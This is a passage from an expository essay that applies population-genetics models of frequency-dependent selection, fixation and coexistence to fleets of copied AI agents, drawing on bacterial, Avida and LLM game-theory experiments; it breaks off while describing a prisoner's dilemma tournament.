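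A variant that survives its first generations rises towards the balance share and then wanders around it until an unusually long run of luck takes it to extinction or fixation. Reaching the farther of these two edges takes a longer run of luck, which in a large population is so much rarer that nearly every such variant ends at the nearer one. The nearer edge is extinction if the balance share is below 50 percent and fixation if it is above, which is why the boundary lies at 50 percent.

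This also explains why the constant-advantage formula works above η/2, even though the advantage shrinks as the variant spreads. The formula mostly measures the risk of dying out while the variant is rare, when its advantage is still close to s_inv. Above η/2, a variant that survives this stage almost always fixes eventually, as it would with a constant advantage. At η/2, the two edges are equally far away, and about half of the variants that survive this stage fix.

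When the advantage s(f) is not linear in the variant's share f, its average over all shares replaces s_inv − η/2. Curvature therefore moves the boundary but does not remove it. A variant that helps a lot up to a share of 30 percent and does slight harm beyond that could still have a positive average advantage and, given enough time, a good chance of fixation.

### Getting established

In a large population, a beneficial variant faces much the same initial risk of dying out by chance whether or not its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Meyer and Shnerb (2018), in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, describe this stage simply for a constant advantage s. Births and deaths are mostly due to chance while the variant has fewer than roughly 1/s copies, and selection takes over above that number. A variant that passes this threshold is said to be established. A single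 copy has about a 2s chance of becoming established when N_eff = N.

With s_inv = 0.01, the zone ends at about 100 copies. In a fleet of 10,000, that is 1 percent of the fleet, and at that share feedback has reduced the advantage by only 4 percent. A single copy therefore has a 1.9 percent chance of reaching the balance share, which is almost 2s_inv. In a fleet of 1,000, 100 copies are 10 percent of the fleet, and the advantage has dropped from 1 percent to 0.6 percent by that point, so the chance of reaching the balance share is 1.5 percent.

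In the example where fixation is almost impossible, about one new variant in 65 still reaches a quarter of the fleet. Rolling a variant out to 5 percent of the fleet hardly improves its chance of fixation, but raises its chance of reaching the balance share to about 51 percent.

Li and colleagues compare selection and drift at each share with the ratio

R = N_eff f |s_inv − ηf|

Drift dominates where R is below 1. For N_eff = 10,000, s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, this happens when the variant's share is below about 1 percent and again when it is between 24 and 26 percent, around the balance share. Between those ranges, selection fairly reliably increases the variant's share. For N_eff = 1,000, R never exceeds 0.63 below the balance share. Selection still has an effect over many generations, but it doesn't clearly outweigh drift at any share in that range.

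By this criterion, a distinct region of coexistence requires s_inv to be above √(4η/N_eff), which is 0.4 percent for the larger population and 1.26 percent for the smaller one. The 1 percent variant meets this requirement only in the larger population, although its balance share in the equation without chance is 25 percent in both.

### How long coexistence lasts

Suppose that a variant has reached its balance share and nobody interferes. Over a long time, its share spends most of its time near f* and little near the edges. If selection and drift are in balance while both types are present, the fraction of time spent near a share f is proportional to

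exp(−α²(f − f*)²) / (f(1 − f))

Apart from the denominator, this is a bell curve centred on f*, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2α²). For N_eff = 1,000 the standard deviation is 11 percentage points, so a share of zero is only about 2.2 standard deviations below the balance share of 25 percent. A variant whose share fluctuates this much will soon disappear. For N_eff = 10,000 the standard deviation is 3.5 points, and zero is about seven standard deviations below the balance share.

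The exponential factor near zero is smaller than at the balance share by a factor of exp(α²f*²). The rarer these visits to the edge, the longer the variant lasts, so the average time until it disappears grows roughly as

T ~ exp(α²f*²) = exp(N_eff s_inv²/η)

Li and colleagues reach this result with Kramers' formula, which physicists use to estimate how long random jolts take to knock a particle out of a dip. The depth of the dip corresponds to the exponent. The formula gives the growth of the waiting time, but a full calculation must also include the slower-changing factors that multiply the exponential.

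In the first example, the exponent is 1,000 × 0.01² / 0.04, or 2.5. In the full diffusion calculation, a variant that starts at its balance share lasts about 2,500 generations on average before it disappears. A neutral variant that starts at 25 percent coexists with its parent for about 1,100 generations on average, so the feedback only slightly more than doubles the duration of coexistence.

If N_eff is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the exponent is 25 and the average time is about 3.5 trillion generations. At one generation per hour, that is about 400 million years. No fleet will run unchanged for nearly that long, so in practice chance will not remove the variant, and an operator or a change in circumstances will have to.

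The exponent depends on the square of the advantage, so coexistence is unlikely to last when the advantage is very small. With s_inv = 0.001 and η = 0.04, the balance share is 2.5 percent, or 25 copies in a fleet of 1,000, and the exponent is 0.025. Chance will soon remove a group this small, even though the variant has an advantage whenever it is rare. Raising the exponent to 10 would take an effective population of 400,000.

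For a given s_inv, doubling the feedback strength η halves both the balance share and the exponent, so the variant disappears sooner. Stronger feedback prolongs coexistence only if the balance share stays the same, which requires s_inv to rise in proportion to η.

When s_inv is above η/2, the parent is usually the one that disappears. Its advantage when rare is η − s_inv, so the exponent becomes N_eff (η − s_inv)²/η. With s_inv = 0.03, the parent settles at 25 percent and lasts about 2,500 generations, like the variant in the first example. The 5.7 percent probability of fixation is therefore the chance that the variant eventually takes over after this long wait. If a generation takes a day, the variant shares the fleet with its parent for almost seven years first.

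In a population of 10,000, that wait is again about 3.5 trillion generations. The formula still gives a probability of fixation close to 6 percent because it sets no time limit, but within any realistic period the fleet would contain both types. For the same reason, the abrupt change at η/2 matters less in large fleets than the formula implies. Whether s_inv is 0.01 or 0.03, a variant that had become established would still be present after a thousand generations. Its share would be 25 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

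### Simulations with fifty species

Li and colleagues tested the formula against simulations of a whole community. They started with 50 competing species, let the community settle, chose a surviving species as the parent, and added a mutant similar to it. The simulation then followed every species, with random births and deaths, until the parent or the mutant died out. To estimate a fixation probability, they used ten mutants of the same parent, adjusted them all to the same invasion fitness, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each.

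When drift was strong compared with the feedback, the results followed Kimura's formula. The researchers then made the random noise 25 times weaker, which made the effective population 25 times larger. Mutants with s_inv between 0 and about η/2 fixed far less often than Kimura's formula predicts, while strongly beneficial mutants still fixed as often as it predicts. The extended formula matched the simulations in both settings.

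All the mutants in these runs started at a share of 9 percent, which lets most beneficial mutants skip the riskiest early stage. The simulations are therefore more informative about what happens after establishment than about the fate of a single copy. The 9 percent start also makes the boundary at η/2 look sharper. In a large population, the probability of fixation jumps there from almost 0 to almost 1 for a mutant that starts at 9 percent, but rises only to about 2s_inv for one that starts as a single copy.

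To measure how long the two types coexist, the researchers ran one mutant 1,000 times under each condition, at three population sizes. The average time until one type disappeared peaked sharply near s_inv = η/2, where the balance share is farthest from both 0 and 1. The height of this peak grew exponentially with N_eff, whereas the longest average time under constant selection, that of neutral mutants, grows only in proportion to N_eff.

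Among runs in which the mutant died out, the average time to extinction peaked at the same place. Above η/2, an established mutant is very unlikely to die out, so most of the remaining extinctions happen early and the average falls again. In another set, with 100,000 runs per mutant, coexistence lasted longest in the communities where a mutant with s_inv = 0 fixed least often. The theory predicts this because fixation probability and coexistence time both depend on α.

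The formula was less accurate in models where species compete by consuming shared resources, though still more accurate than Kimura's. It missed the simulated probabilities for some mutants with s_inv between 0 and η, the range in which mutants can coexist with their parents. It also became inaccurate when parent and mutant were no longer very similar. The theory therefore probably applies better to a new version of an agent with one changed sentence than to one built on a different model.

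These simulations draw the strengths of all interactions at random. They test whether a single equation can replace 50, not whether real communities or fleets of agents resemble the simulated ones.

### Heterozygote advantage

Geneticists worked out the effects of such a line more than sixty years ago, for diploid organisms in which heterozygotes (individuals with two different versions of a gene) do better than homozygotes (those with two identical versions). Let the fitness of heterozygotes be 1, that of individuals with two mutant copies 1 − s₁, and that of individuals with two normal copies 1 − s₂. The share p of the mutant gene then changes in each generation by approximately

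p(1 − p)[s₂ − (s₁ + s₂)p]

This is the same straight line, with s_inv = s₂ and η = s₁ + s₂. The probabilities are the same as for agents after accounting for the two gene copies in each individual.

Li and colleagues credit earlier work for the mathematics. Their boundary at η/2 corresponds to the 50 percent balance share at which Nei and Roychoudhury's result changes direction. *A century of theories of balancing selection* (Ruzicka, Zwoinska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on selection that maintains several versions of a gene.

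Robertson (1962), in *Selection for heterozygotes in small populations*, found that heterozygote advantage can speed up the loss of variety instead of preserving it. As later geneticists summarise his result, the advantage does little to delay fixation if selection is weak or the balance share lies outside the range from 20 to 80 percent.

An operator who relies on negative feedback to keep two versions in use can lose one of them sooner than by leaving matters to chance. Suppose that N_eff = 1,000, η = 0.04 and s_inv = 0.002, so that the balance share is 5 percent, and that the operator starts the variant on half the fleet. Without selection, one type would disappear after about 1,390 generations on average. With the feedback, the average is only about 570, because selection drives the variant down from 50 percent towards 5 percent, where drift easily eliminates it.

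Even a balance share at the edge of Robertson's range can last if the advantage is strong enough. *Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity* applies his results to fertility genes in domestic sheep, assuming that the two kinds of individual with identical copies are 12.5 and 50 percent less fit than those with one of each. This gives a balance share of 20 percent. In a population with an effective size of only 176 sheep, the advantage slows the loss of variety by drift about a hundredfold. In the notation for agents, s_inv is 0.125, η is 0.625 and there are 352 gene copies, which gives an exponent of 8.8.

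### When the advantage also fluctuates

So far the line has been fixed, but a quiet week or a software update may shift it. Ohta and Kimura (1972), in *Fixation time of overdominant alleles influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity*, studied heterozygote advantage whose strength varies at random from one generation to the next. They chose the case most favourable to coexistence, in which both kinds of homozygote have the same average fitness disadvantage s and the balance share is 50 percent. Even then, selection shortened coexistence instead of prolonging it when the variance of the disadvantages was more than about 2s, which is η in the notation used for agents.

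Simulations of a population with an effective size of 40, run 200 times for each case, tested this. With an average disadvantage of 0.2 and a variance of 0.025, both versions of the gene lasted about 2,700 generations on average. When the variance rose to 0.2, they lasted 158 generations. With an average disadvantage of 0.05 and the same variance of 0.2, they lasted only 54 generations, about half the 111 expected without selection.

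For η = 0.04, the critical variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percent per generation, which is a large swing for a variant with an advantage of 1 or 2 percent. For variants with much smaller advantages, modest changes in customers' questions might be enough to reach the critical variance.

Meyer and Shnerb show that rapid fluctuations can also have the opposite effect, depending on how individuals compete. In one of their models, two randomly chosen individuals fight and the winner replaces the loser. Fluctuations produce no stabilising feedback there. In the other, individuals die at random and all the others compete to fill the gap, as trees in a forest do with their seeds. If the advantage switches quickly between s₀ + γ and s₀ − γ, where s₀ is its average, the average push on the share in this second model becomes

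[s₀ + γ²(1/2 − f)] f(1 − f)

This is also a straight line in f, with η = γ² and s_inv = s₀ + γ²/2. For rapid swings of 20 percent in either direction, η is 0.04. A variant with no average advantage then has an s_inv of 0.02 and a balance share of 50 percent. The swings also make the share more erratic, so coexistence may not last as long as it would with steady feedback of the same strength.

Like the forest, the hypothetical company removes agents at random and chooses which to duplicate according to performance. If its customers' questions changed quickly enough, with one prompt better on some days and its rival on others, each prompt could have a growth advantage when rare, even if no database slowed down. The stabilising effect is strongest when the swings are shortest and fades if each one lasts many generations.

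## How competition and other species create the feedback

The feedback strength η depends on what the parent and the variant share. As a variant spreads, it changes the load on a database, the supply of food or the numbers of its competitors, and this change may help one version more than the other. The simplest example is two strains of bacteria that live on the same sugar.

### One shared food supply

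Suppose a faster and a slower strain share a fixed amount of sugar each morning. While the sugar lasts, the faster strain gains on the slower one at a steady rate per hour. If most of the cells are from the slower strain, the sugar lasts eight hours. If most are from the faster strain, it lasts seven, so the faster strain has one less hour to gain. Its daily advantage is smaller when it is common, even though it grows just as fast.

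In *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023) found a possible case while measuring the effects of disabling genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Disabling the gene *pykF* gave cells an advantage of about 12 percent per generation while they were rare, compared with about 4 percent in earlier measurements where the mutant made up a sizeable part of the population. The two research groups had disabled the gene in different ways, which could also explain the gap.

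Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) later ran a more systematic test in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*. They studied five beneficial mutations from the early years of the biologist Richard Lenski's experiment, begun in 1988, in which *E. coli* populations grow on a small daily portion of glucose. From strains that other researchers had already built, they used all those carrying one or two of the mutations. Each single mutant competed against the ancestor, and each double mutant competed separately against the ancestor and its two single-mutant parents, for a total of 35 pairings. The strains carried red or yellow fluorescent tags so that the researchers could count them in a mixture. In each competition, one strain started at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 percent of the population, and the researchers tracked its share over two daily cycles of growth and hundredfold dilution.

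They measured fitness as the change in the *logit* of the share over one cycle:

s(f0) = logit(f1) − logit(f0), where logit(f) = ln(f / (1 − f))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of variant to parent. A constant advantage multiplies this ratio by the same factor every day, so the logit rises by the same amount each day whatever the variant's starting share. The gain in percentage points depends on that share. A logit rise of 0.288, for example, takes a variant from 1 to 1.33 percent, from 20 to 25 percent, or from 80 to 84.2 percent.

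The advantage depended on the starting share in about 80 percent of the pairings. It clearly fell as the strain became more common in about 75 percent, and rose in two pairings. Parent and variant can coexist only if the advantage changes sign. The researchers could identify such a change with some confidence in only two pairings, both between a double mutant and one of its single-mutant parents. In most of the other pairings, η was positive but smaller than the advantage when rare, so the better strain would still take over, though it typically took hundreds of generations longer in the team's simulations.

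A small model explains both the frequent decline and the rarity of sign changes. Let r be the growth rate of whichever strain is in the majority, n0 its number of cells in the morning, R0 the amount of sugar, and a the sugar needed per new cell. The sugar then lasts for a time

T = (1/r) ln(1 + R0 / (a n0))

and the variant's advantage over the day is T times the difference between the two growth rates. Under Lenski's routine the population grows a hundredfold each day, so the logarithm is ln(100), or about 4.6. A variant that grows 10 percent faster than its parent has an advantage of 0.46 per day when it is rare and 0.42 when it is common. If it grows only 1 percent faster, the two figures are 0.0461 and 0.0456, and the feedback is almost too small to notice.

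In general, if the variant grows faster by a small fraction δ, its advantage is proportional to δ and its feedback to δ². This fits another finding by Ascensao and colleagues that strains with a larger advantage when rare also tended to lose more of it as they spread. Excluding measurement error, the size of the advantage when rare explained about half of the variation in how steeply it fell.

The time T is positive whichever strain is common, so the faster strain always keeps some advantage. Running out of food sooner can shrink that advantage but cannot reverse it, so the two changes of sign must have had another cause. Hourly counts during the first ten hours of growth revealed some of the other interactions. Single mutants at first grew more slowly than the ancestor, then overtook it after about three hours, and at that stage did better when mutants were in the majority. Towards the end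 of growth they did better when the ancestor was in the majority. For three of the five mutants, these effects cancelled over the full day, so measuring only daily totals would have missed their interactions with the ancestor.

In the same experiments, two strains' advantages over their common ancestor did not always accurately predict how they would do against each other. If A beats the ancestor by 0.3 and B beats it by 0.1, subtraction predicts that A will beat B by 0.2. For several combinations of strains, such predictions were wrong, typically by around 20 percent in either direction. An operator who tests ten new prompts against the current one therefore may not learn which of the ten would beat the others.

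The food-supply mechanism doesn't apply to the hypothetical support agents, because the company replaces 50 copies a day however fast they work. Agents that copied themselves and drew on one daily allowance of computing time would be much more like the bacteria. A variant that copied itself slightly faster would use up the allowance sooner as it spread, but it would still outcompete the others.

### The reaction of a whole community

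Li and colleagues start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of competing species. Species i has an abundance N_i, which changes at the rate

dN_i/dt = N_i (r_i − N_i − Σ_j A_ij N_j) + √(2D N_i) ξ_i(t)

The expression in brackets is the growth rate per individual. It starts at r_i, the rate in an empty environment, and falls by N_i because members of a species crowd one another. It also falls by A_ij N_j for every other species j, where A_ij measures how much species j harms species i. The last term adds randomness in births and deaths, where ξ_i is the noise and D sets its strength.

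Nobody could measure all the coefficients for a community of 50 species, so the model draws them at random. Only a few statistics matter. These include σ, which measures how much the coefficients vary from pair to pair, and the reciprocity γ, which is the correlation between A_ij and A_ji. If γ is 1, a species that harms a competitor more than average also suffers more than average from it. If γ is negative, one species in a pair tends to gain where the other loses, as with predators and prey.

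Now take the growth rate of the variant (m for mutant) and subtract that of the parent (p). This gives the variant's advantage at any moment:

s(f) = (r_m − r_p) + (1 − A_mp) N_p − (1 − A_pm) N_m − Σ_i (A_mi − A_pi) N_i

The two middle terms describe how parent and variant crowd each other. Li and colleagues set both A_mp and A_pm to the similarity ρ, so that each version suffers slightly less from the other than from its own kind. If N0 is their combined abundance, these terms add up to N0(1 − ρ)(1 − 2f). The variant benefits when rare because it competes mostly with the parent, and it loses this benefit as it spreads and competes more with itself. As its share goes from 0 to 100 percent, this direct effect lowers its advantage by 2N0(1 − ρ).

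The sum at the end covers all the other species, and it changes as their abundances respond to the variant. When the variant replaces the parent, some of these species face slightly more competition and others slightly less. Each change in competition is tiny, so the researchers treat the response as proportional to it. The constant of proportionality is the susceptibility ν, the average change in a species' abundance when its growth rate r_i shifts by one unit. The researchers also assume that the community responds much faster than the variant spreads.

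In a large random community most of the individual reactions cancel. What survives the averaging is the correlation between how much a species harms the variant and how much the variant harms it. This method, which physicists call dynamical mean-field theory, replaces dozens of equations with one extra term in the variant's advantage:

γσ²ν(1 − ρ) N0 (2f − 1)

For positive γ the term *grows* with the variant's share. The species that harm the variant most are also the ones it harms most, so by spreading it thins out its own worst competitors. Combining this with the direct effect, and using a known result that expresses ν through the fraction of species that survive, gives the feedback strength:

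η = N0 (1 − ρ) (1 + √(1 − 4γσ²φ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on η |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | Combined abundance of parent and variant | η grows in proportion |
| ρ | Similarity of parent and variant in their interactions | η falls to zero as ρ approaches 1 |
| γ | Reciprocity of interactions between species | Positive γ lowers η, negative γ raises it |
| σ | Variation in the strength of interactions | Strengthens the effect of γ |
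| φ | Fraction of the original species that survive | Strengthens the effect of γ |

When interactions are reciprocal, the expression under the root reaches zero at φ = 1/(4γσ²). This is the most species a community can hold, and ecologists call a community at this limit fully packed. The bracket equals 2 with no other species and 1 in a fully packed community, so other species can reduce the feedback by at most half.

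Li and colleagues describe the feedback as an effect of the community and say that η is zero without one. Their formula does not support this when competition is reciprocal, because it gives the largest feedback, 2N0(1 − ρ), when parent and variant are alone. In the settings they used for their main fixation tests (γ = 1 and σ = 0.4), the other species could remove at most a fifth of the feedback, and the rest came from the direct difference between parent and variant. The other species add to the feedback only if γ is negative.

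The direct part depends on the choice to set A_mp and A_pm to ρ. This is reasonable if competition comes from overlapping needs, because two versions with slightly different needs will compete slightly less with each other than with their own copies. But if parent and variant competed with each other exactly as much as with their own copies, both coefficients would be 1 and the direct part would vanish. Only the community term would remain, and with positive γ the variant would do *better* as it spread.

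### Open niches

Packing can still greatly change a variant's chance of fixation, because the feedback η appears inside an exponential in the fixation formula. With N0 = 1, ρ = 0.98 and reciprocal interactions, η is close to 0.04 in a sparse community and 0.02 in a fully packed one. For a single copy with s_inv = 0.015 in a population with N = N_eff = 1,000, the probability of fixation is 2 in a million in the sparse community and 2.8 percent in the packed one.

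The simulations matched this, at least in direction. Mutants fixed more often when σ was raised from 0.4 to 0.7, which packs the community more tightly. Fixation depended on how close the number of surviving species came to the maximum, and the number by itself was not a good predictor.

The effect is stronger in a second version of the model, where species compete only by eating the same resources. There the feedback is

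η = 2κσ² (φ_R − (S/M)φ_N) (1 − ρ) N0

S and M are the numbers of species and resources at the start, φ_N and φ_R are the fractions of each that remain, and σ now measures the variation in diets. The reciprocity κ is the correlation between how much a species benefits from a resource and how much of that resource it uses up. The bracket measures the open niches. If 45 of 50 resources remain and 20 of 50 species survive, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. If as many species survive as resources remain, the bracket is zero and so is η.

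At a steady state, every surviving species must have a growth rate of zero, which gives one condition per species. With as many species as resources, these conditions fix the level of every resource. If a variant eats more of one resource, the numbers of its competitors change until that resource returns to its old level. The variant cannot alter its own food supply, so its advantage stays constant and Kimura's formula applies.

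Agents can have something similar without any competitors. If the order database in the support example automatically added servers whenever queries slowed down, response times would stay the same no matter how many copies performed the look-up. The extra sentence would keep its advantage, but the database bill would rise.

### Why near-identical variants seldom coexist

The model also implies that a very small change to a parent is unlikely to produce lasting coexistence. The invasion fitness is s_inv = Δ + η/2, where Δ is the variant's average advantage over all shares from 0 to 100 percent. A variant that differs from its parent but is on average neither better nor worse has Δ = 0 and settles at a share of 50 percent. Variant and parent can coexist if Δ lies between −η/2 and η/2.

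How large is Δ likely to be? In the model, each of the variant's interactions has correlation ρ with the parent's. Two random quantities with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ differ by an amount with a variance of 2(1 − ρ). Some of these differences help the variant and others hurt it. Adding them up over all species, weighted by abundance, gives a total that is typically about

σ √(2(1 − ρ)) √(average of N_i²)

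A typical advantage or disadvantage is therefore proportional to √(1 − ρ), while the feedback is proportional to 1 − ρ. If a variant becomes so similar to its parent that 1 − ρ is 100 times smaller, its typical advantage becomes 10 times smaller and its feedback 100 times smaller.

The table shows how this affects the chances of coexistence. It assumes that Δ follows a bell curve around zero and that both Δ and η are typically about 4 percent at ρ = 0.9. The last column gives the effective population size at which the exponent for the duration of coexistence reaches 10, for a pair that settles at 50 percent each.

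| Similarity ρ | Typical size of Δ | Feedback η | Variants able to coexist | N_eff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 4% | 38% | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 13% | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 4% | 100,000 |

Near-identical variants coexist with their parents only if their average advantage is unusually close to zero. Even then, drift shortens the coexistence unless the population is large. This is a reason to use the constant-advantage formula for most small edits to an agent.

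The advantage and the feedback scale differently because an advantage requires only one difference between the variant and its parent, while feedback requires two. A variant can gain an advantage by depending less than its parent on something scarce. For that advantage to change as the variant spreads, the variant must also have a different *effect* on the same scarce thing. The feedback depends on the product of these two differences, so when both are small, it is much smaller than the advantage. Likewise, for the bacteria on one sugar, a growth rate that is higher by a fraction δ gives an advantage proportional to δ and a feedback proportional to δ².

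The argument assumes that the differences between versions are small and spread over many interactions, and one sentence in a prompt can make that assumption false. The look-up sentence leaves the support agent almost unchanged, so an overall measure of similarity would be close to 1. But it makes the agent load the database much more and depend on it much more. Because both changes involve the same resource, feedback can be strong even between versions that look almost the same. An operator who wants to anticipate coexistence can therefore look for a specific bottleneck that the new version both strains and relies on.

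### Coexistence in Lenski's populations

In Lenski's experiment, genetic sequencing showed that 9 of the 12 populations of *E. coli* split into two lineages that lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations, as Ascensao and colleagues recount in their 2023 work. The experiment's design made coexistence seem very unlikely. All the populations come from one ancestor and live in well-mixed flasks with a single added sugar, and every day someone transfers about 1 percent of each population to fresh medium.

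*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* notes that in some populations two lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations while new mutations continued to reach fixation within each. Ordinary competition between beneficial mutations can delay a takeover, but it does not easily explain a delay that long.

In the population biologists know best, the two types are called L and S because they form large and small colonies on a plate. They separated after about 6,000 generations. L grows roughly 20 percent faster than S on glucose but, like other fast-growing *E. coli*, releases acetate as waste. S is better at living on what remains when the glucose is gone.

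Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, trace the coexistence of L and S to two biochemical constraints. Above a certain speed, cells can grow faster only by fermenting more of their glucose, which produces more acetate. Faster growth on glucose also makes it harder for cells to reverse their metabolism afterwards, so a fast strain takes longer to switch to acetate. When L is common, it leaves behind a lot of acetate, which S starts consuming first. When L is rare, there is little acetate, so fast growth on glucose is a bigger advantage.

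Here the variant's growth creates a food for its rival, so its advantage can become a disadvantage. Mixtures that started with L and S at 10:1, 1:1 or 1:10 all reached the same stable ratio within days. When the researchers added a large amount of acetate to the daily medium, S no longer needed L to produce it, and L died out. L also died out when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the cells release no acetate. These interventions are better evidence for the mechanism than the long coexistence alone, which could have had several causes.

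Two foods can produce the same result even if neither is a waste product. *Diauxic lags explain unexpected coexistence in multi‐resource environments* describes two bacteria, Pa and Aci2, that live on alanine and glutamate. If Pa becomes too common, glutamate runs out sooner and alanine later. The longer-lasting alanine gives Aci2 more time for its initial fast growth, and the shorter-lasting glutamate leaves Pa less time to catch up. A change in how long food lasts can favour the rival when there are two foods, but could only shrink an advantage if there were one.

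L and S were closely related when they split, but they used food too differently to count as near-identical, so their coexistence is compatible with the argument from similarity. The mix of the two types also affected which further mutations were useful. When Ascensao and colleagues disabled nearly every non-essential gene in both types, the gains and losses were generally larger when the mutated type was in the minority, and few of the beneficial changes had the same value in every mixture. The value of an improvement to one lineage could therefore depend on how common the other lineage was, as well as on any competition with its own immediate parent.

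### Self-copying programs

Experiments with simple computer programs show the same dependence on limited resources without any biochemistry. Avida is a software environment in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Each new copy replaces a randomly chosen program, so the population stays the same size. Programs that perform logic operations such as AND or OR get extra processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

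Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, ran populations of 3,000 programs with nine such operations. Each operation used up its own resource, and its reward fell as more programs performed it. The researchers varied the inflow of resources over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each level. Every run began with one kind of program that could copy itself but perform none of the operations.

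At very low inflow, the rewards did not make up for what it took to earn them, and no lasting branches formed. At very high inflow, resources were practically unlimited, so it did not matter how many programs used the same one, and the fastest copier dominated. At intermediate inflow, several species evolved from the single ancestor and coexisted, up to six in one run. (Since the programs do not mate, a species here means a group with a recent common ancestor.) Each of the six used at least one resource more than any of the others. When the researchers switched off mutation and reduced one species to a small number, it grew back to its former level, as negative frequency dependence predicts.

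*Evolved digital ecosystems* (Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues, 2013) tested how stable such communities are by repeating the set-up at an intermediate inflow, with 100 runs of a million updates each (updates are Avida's unit of time). The runs ended with 3.55 species on average. The counting method can overcount somewhat, because its calibration allowed up to a quarter of runs with unlimited resources to appear to have two species when they had one, but an average of 3.55 is well above what that error could produce.

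In other runs, the team deleted most of the population halfway through, sometimes leaving only one program. The survivors' descendants diversified again and filled the same roles, and by the end the number of species was no different from that in the undisturbed runs. This was much more drastic than removing one minority variant, but it did not reduce the final variety because the resources that supported several species were still there.

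The particular species did not last, however. In *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, Olson (2013) reports that they changed drastically over half a million updates, or roughly 60,000 generations, even when nobody disturbed them. A community can keep the same number of species and use the same resources while individual species come and go. Avida programs, with only 100 instructions, are far simpler than language-model agents, but they copy themselves without an operator choosing which ones to keep. If agents did the same, the number of coexisting types would be weak evidence of how long any one of them had been there.

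### When further evolution ends coexistence

The balance share shifts if either the variant or its parent improves. Suppose again that s_inv = 0.01 and η = 0.04, so that the variant settles at 25 percent. If the parent then gains an unrelated improvement worth 0.5 percent at every share, the variant's invasion fitness falls to 0.005 and its balance share to 12.5 percent. An improvement of 1 percent or more in the parent eliminates the variant, while an improvement of 3 percent in the variant eliminates the parent. An improvement of size b moves the balance share by b/η, so stronger feedback makes the pair less sensitive to improvements.

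Useful mutations can arise more often in a common type because it has more members. Unless it has almost no room left to improve, it therefore tends to improve faster than the rare type, and a small initial difference in shares can grow until the rare type disappears. An operator may produce the same effect by tuning the main version of an agent every week and leaving the minority version alone.

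A third type can also break up an established pair. In the computer model of Mukherjee and colleagues, two strains often coexisted, but adding a distinct third strain always eliminated one of the three. The team then simulated evolution by introducing a strain with a random growth rate each time another died out. From 10,000 different starting points, the simulations broke up many earlier pairs before converging on the same two growth rates, one close to the biochemical maximum and the other much slower. After that, only strains almost identical to one of the pair could invade. In Avida, Chow and colleagues found that a new species occasionally outcompeted two existing ones at once, though the number of species often recovered later.

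Large populations add another obstacle because many improvements spread in them at the same time. Mathematical models of two-food competition predict that established types have an advantage over newcomers under these conditions. A mutant that exploits a neglected food can arise from an otherwise mediocre individual and still spread, because its new diet makes up for its other weaknesses. As it spreads, the food becomes scarcer and that benefit shrinks. The mutant's descendants must then compete with rivals whose best members were ahead of them from the start, so they settle at a lower share than the two-type theory predicts and are more likely to die out in the long run.

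In the same models, the majority repeatedly produces mutants that switch to the minority's food and replace the lineage living on it. Both diets persist, but the rarer one does not stay with the same lineage. Lenski's L and S have remained separate lineages for much longer than this theory predicts, and biologists cannot yet fully explain why.

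## Experiments with competing and copied AI agents

Researchers have made language-model agents compete mostly by having them play games for points. The points an agent earns in an encounter are its *payoff*, and in most of these studies a type of agent that earns more leaves more copies. Four payoffs are enough to calculate a variant's invasion fitness and feedback strength.

### From payoffs to s_inv and η

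Suppose that agents meet in random pairs. The variant earns a against another copy of itself and b against the parent. The parent earns c against the variant and d against another parent. If the variant has a share f of a large population, a fraction f of everybody's opponents are variants, so the average payoffs are

variant: af + b(1 − f)

parent: cf + d(1 − f)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the variant's advantage:

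(b − d) − (b + c − a − d)f

This is the line s(f) = s_inv − ηf again, with

s_inv = b − d and η = b + c − a − d

A rare variant almost always meets parents, so only b and d matter at first. When the parent is rare, only a and c matter, and the variant's advantage is a − c. Parent and variant can therefore coexist if b is greater than d and c is greater than a. Selection favours fixation overall if a + b is greater than c + d, with the boundary at s_inv = η/2.

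Payoffs are in points, while s_inv and η are growth rates, so an experiment needs a rule for converting one into the other. If agents gain copies in proportion to their payoffs, the conversion is to divide by the average payoff, so a lead of 1 point when the average is 100 gives an advantage of about 1 percent. Many studies instead use the *Fermi rule*, in which an agent compares itself with another and switches to the other's type with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)). The gap is how much more the other agent earned, and β sets how strongly agents respond to it. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing under proportional copying, but under the Fermi rule it makes both s_inv and η about ten times larger, as long as they stay small. The balance share then stays the same, but the exponent that determines how long coexistence lasts also grows tenfold.

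As an example of coexistence, suppose two agents share each job and one check catches most mistakes. The parent never checks, and two parents working together score 100 points each. The variant checks, which lowers its own score by 2 points and raises both agents' scores by 3. A second check brings no further gain. Then a = 101, b = 101, c = 103 and d = 100, so s_inv is 1 point, η is 3 points, and the balance share is one third. With proportional copying, s_inv and η are about 0.01 and 0.03. In a population with N = N_eff = 1,000, a single checking agent would take over only about twice in a million attempts, because agents that skip the check do better once enough others perform it.

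### Tournaments that end with one type

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) report an experimental example with a threshold in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

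The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs. An agent inherits only an attitude, and it draws one of the 25 matching programs at random for each match of 1,000 rounds. The team repeated this with three styles of prompt. "Default" describes the game directly, "Refine" also has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and "Prose" disguises the game as another situation, such as a trade negotiation.

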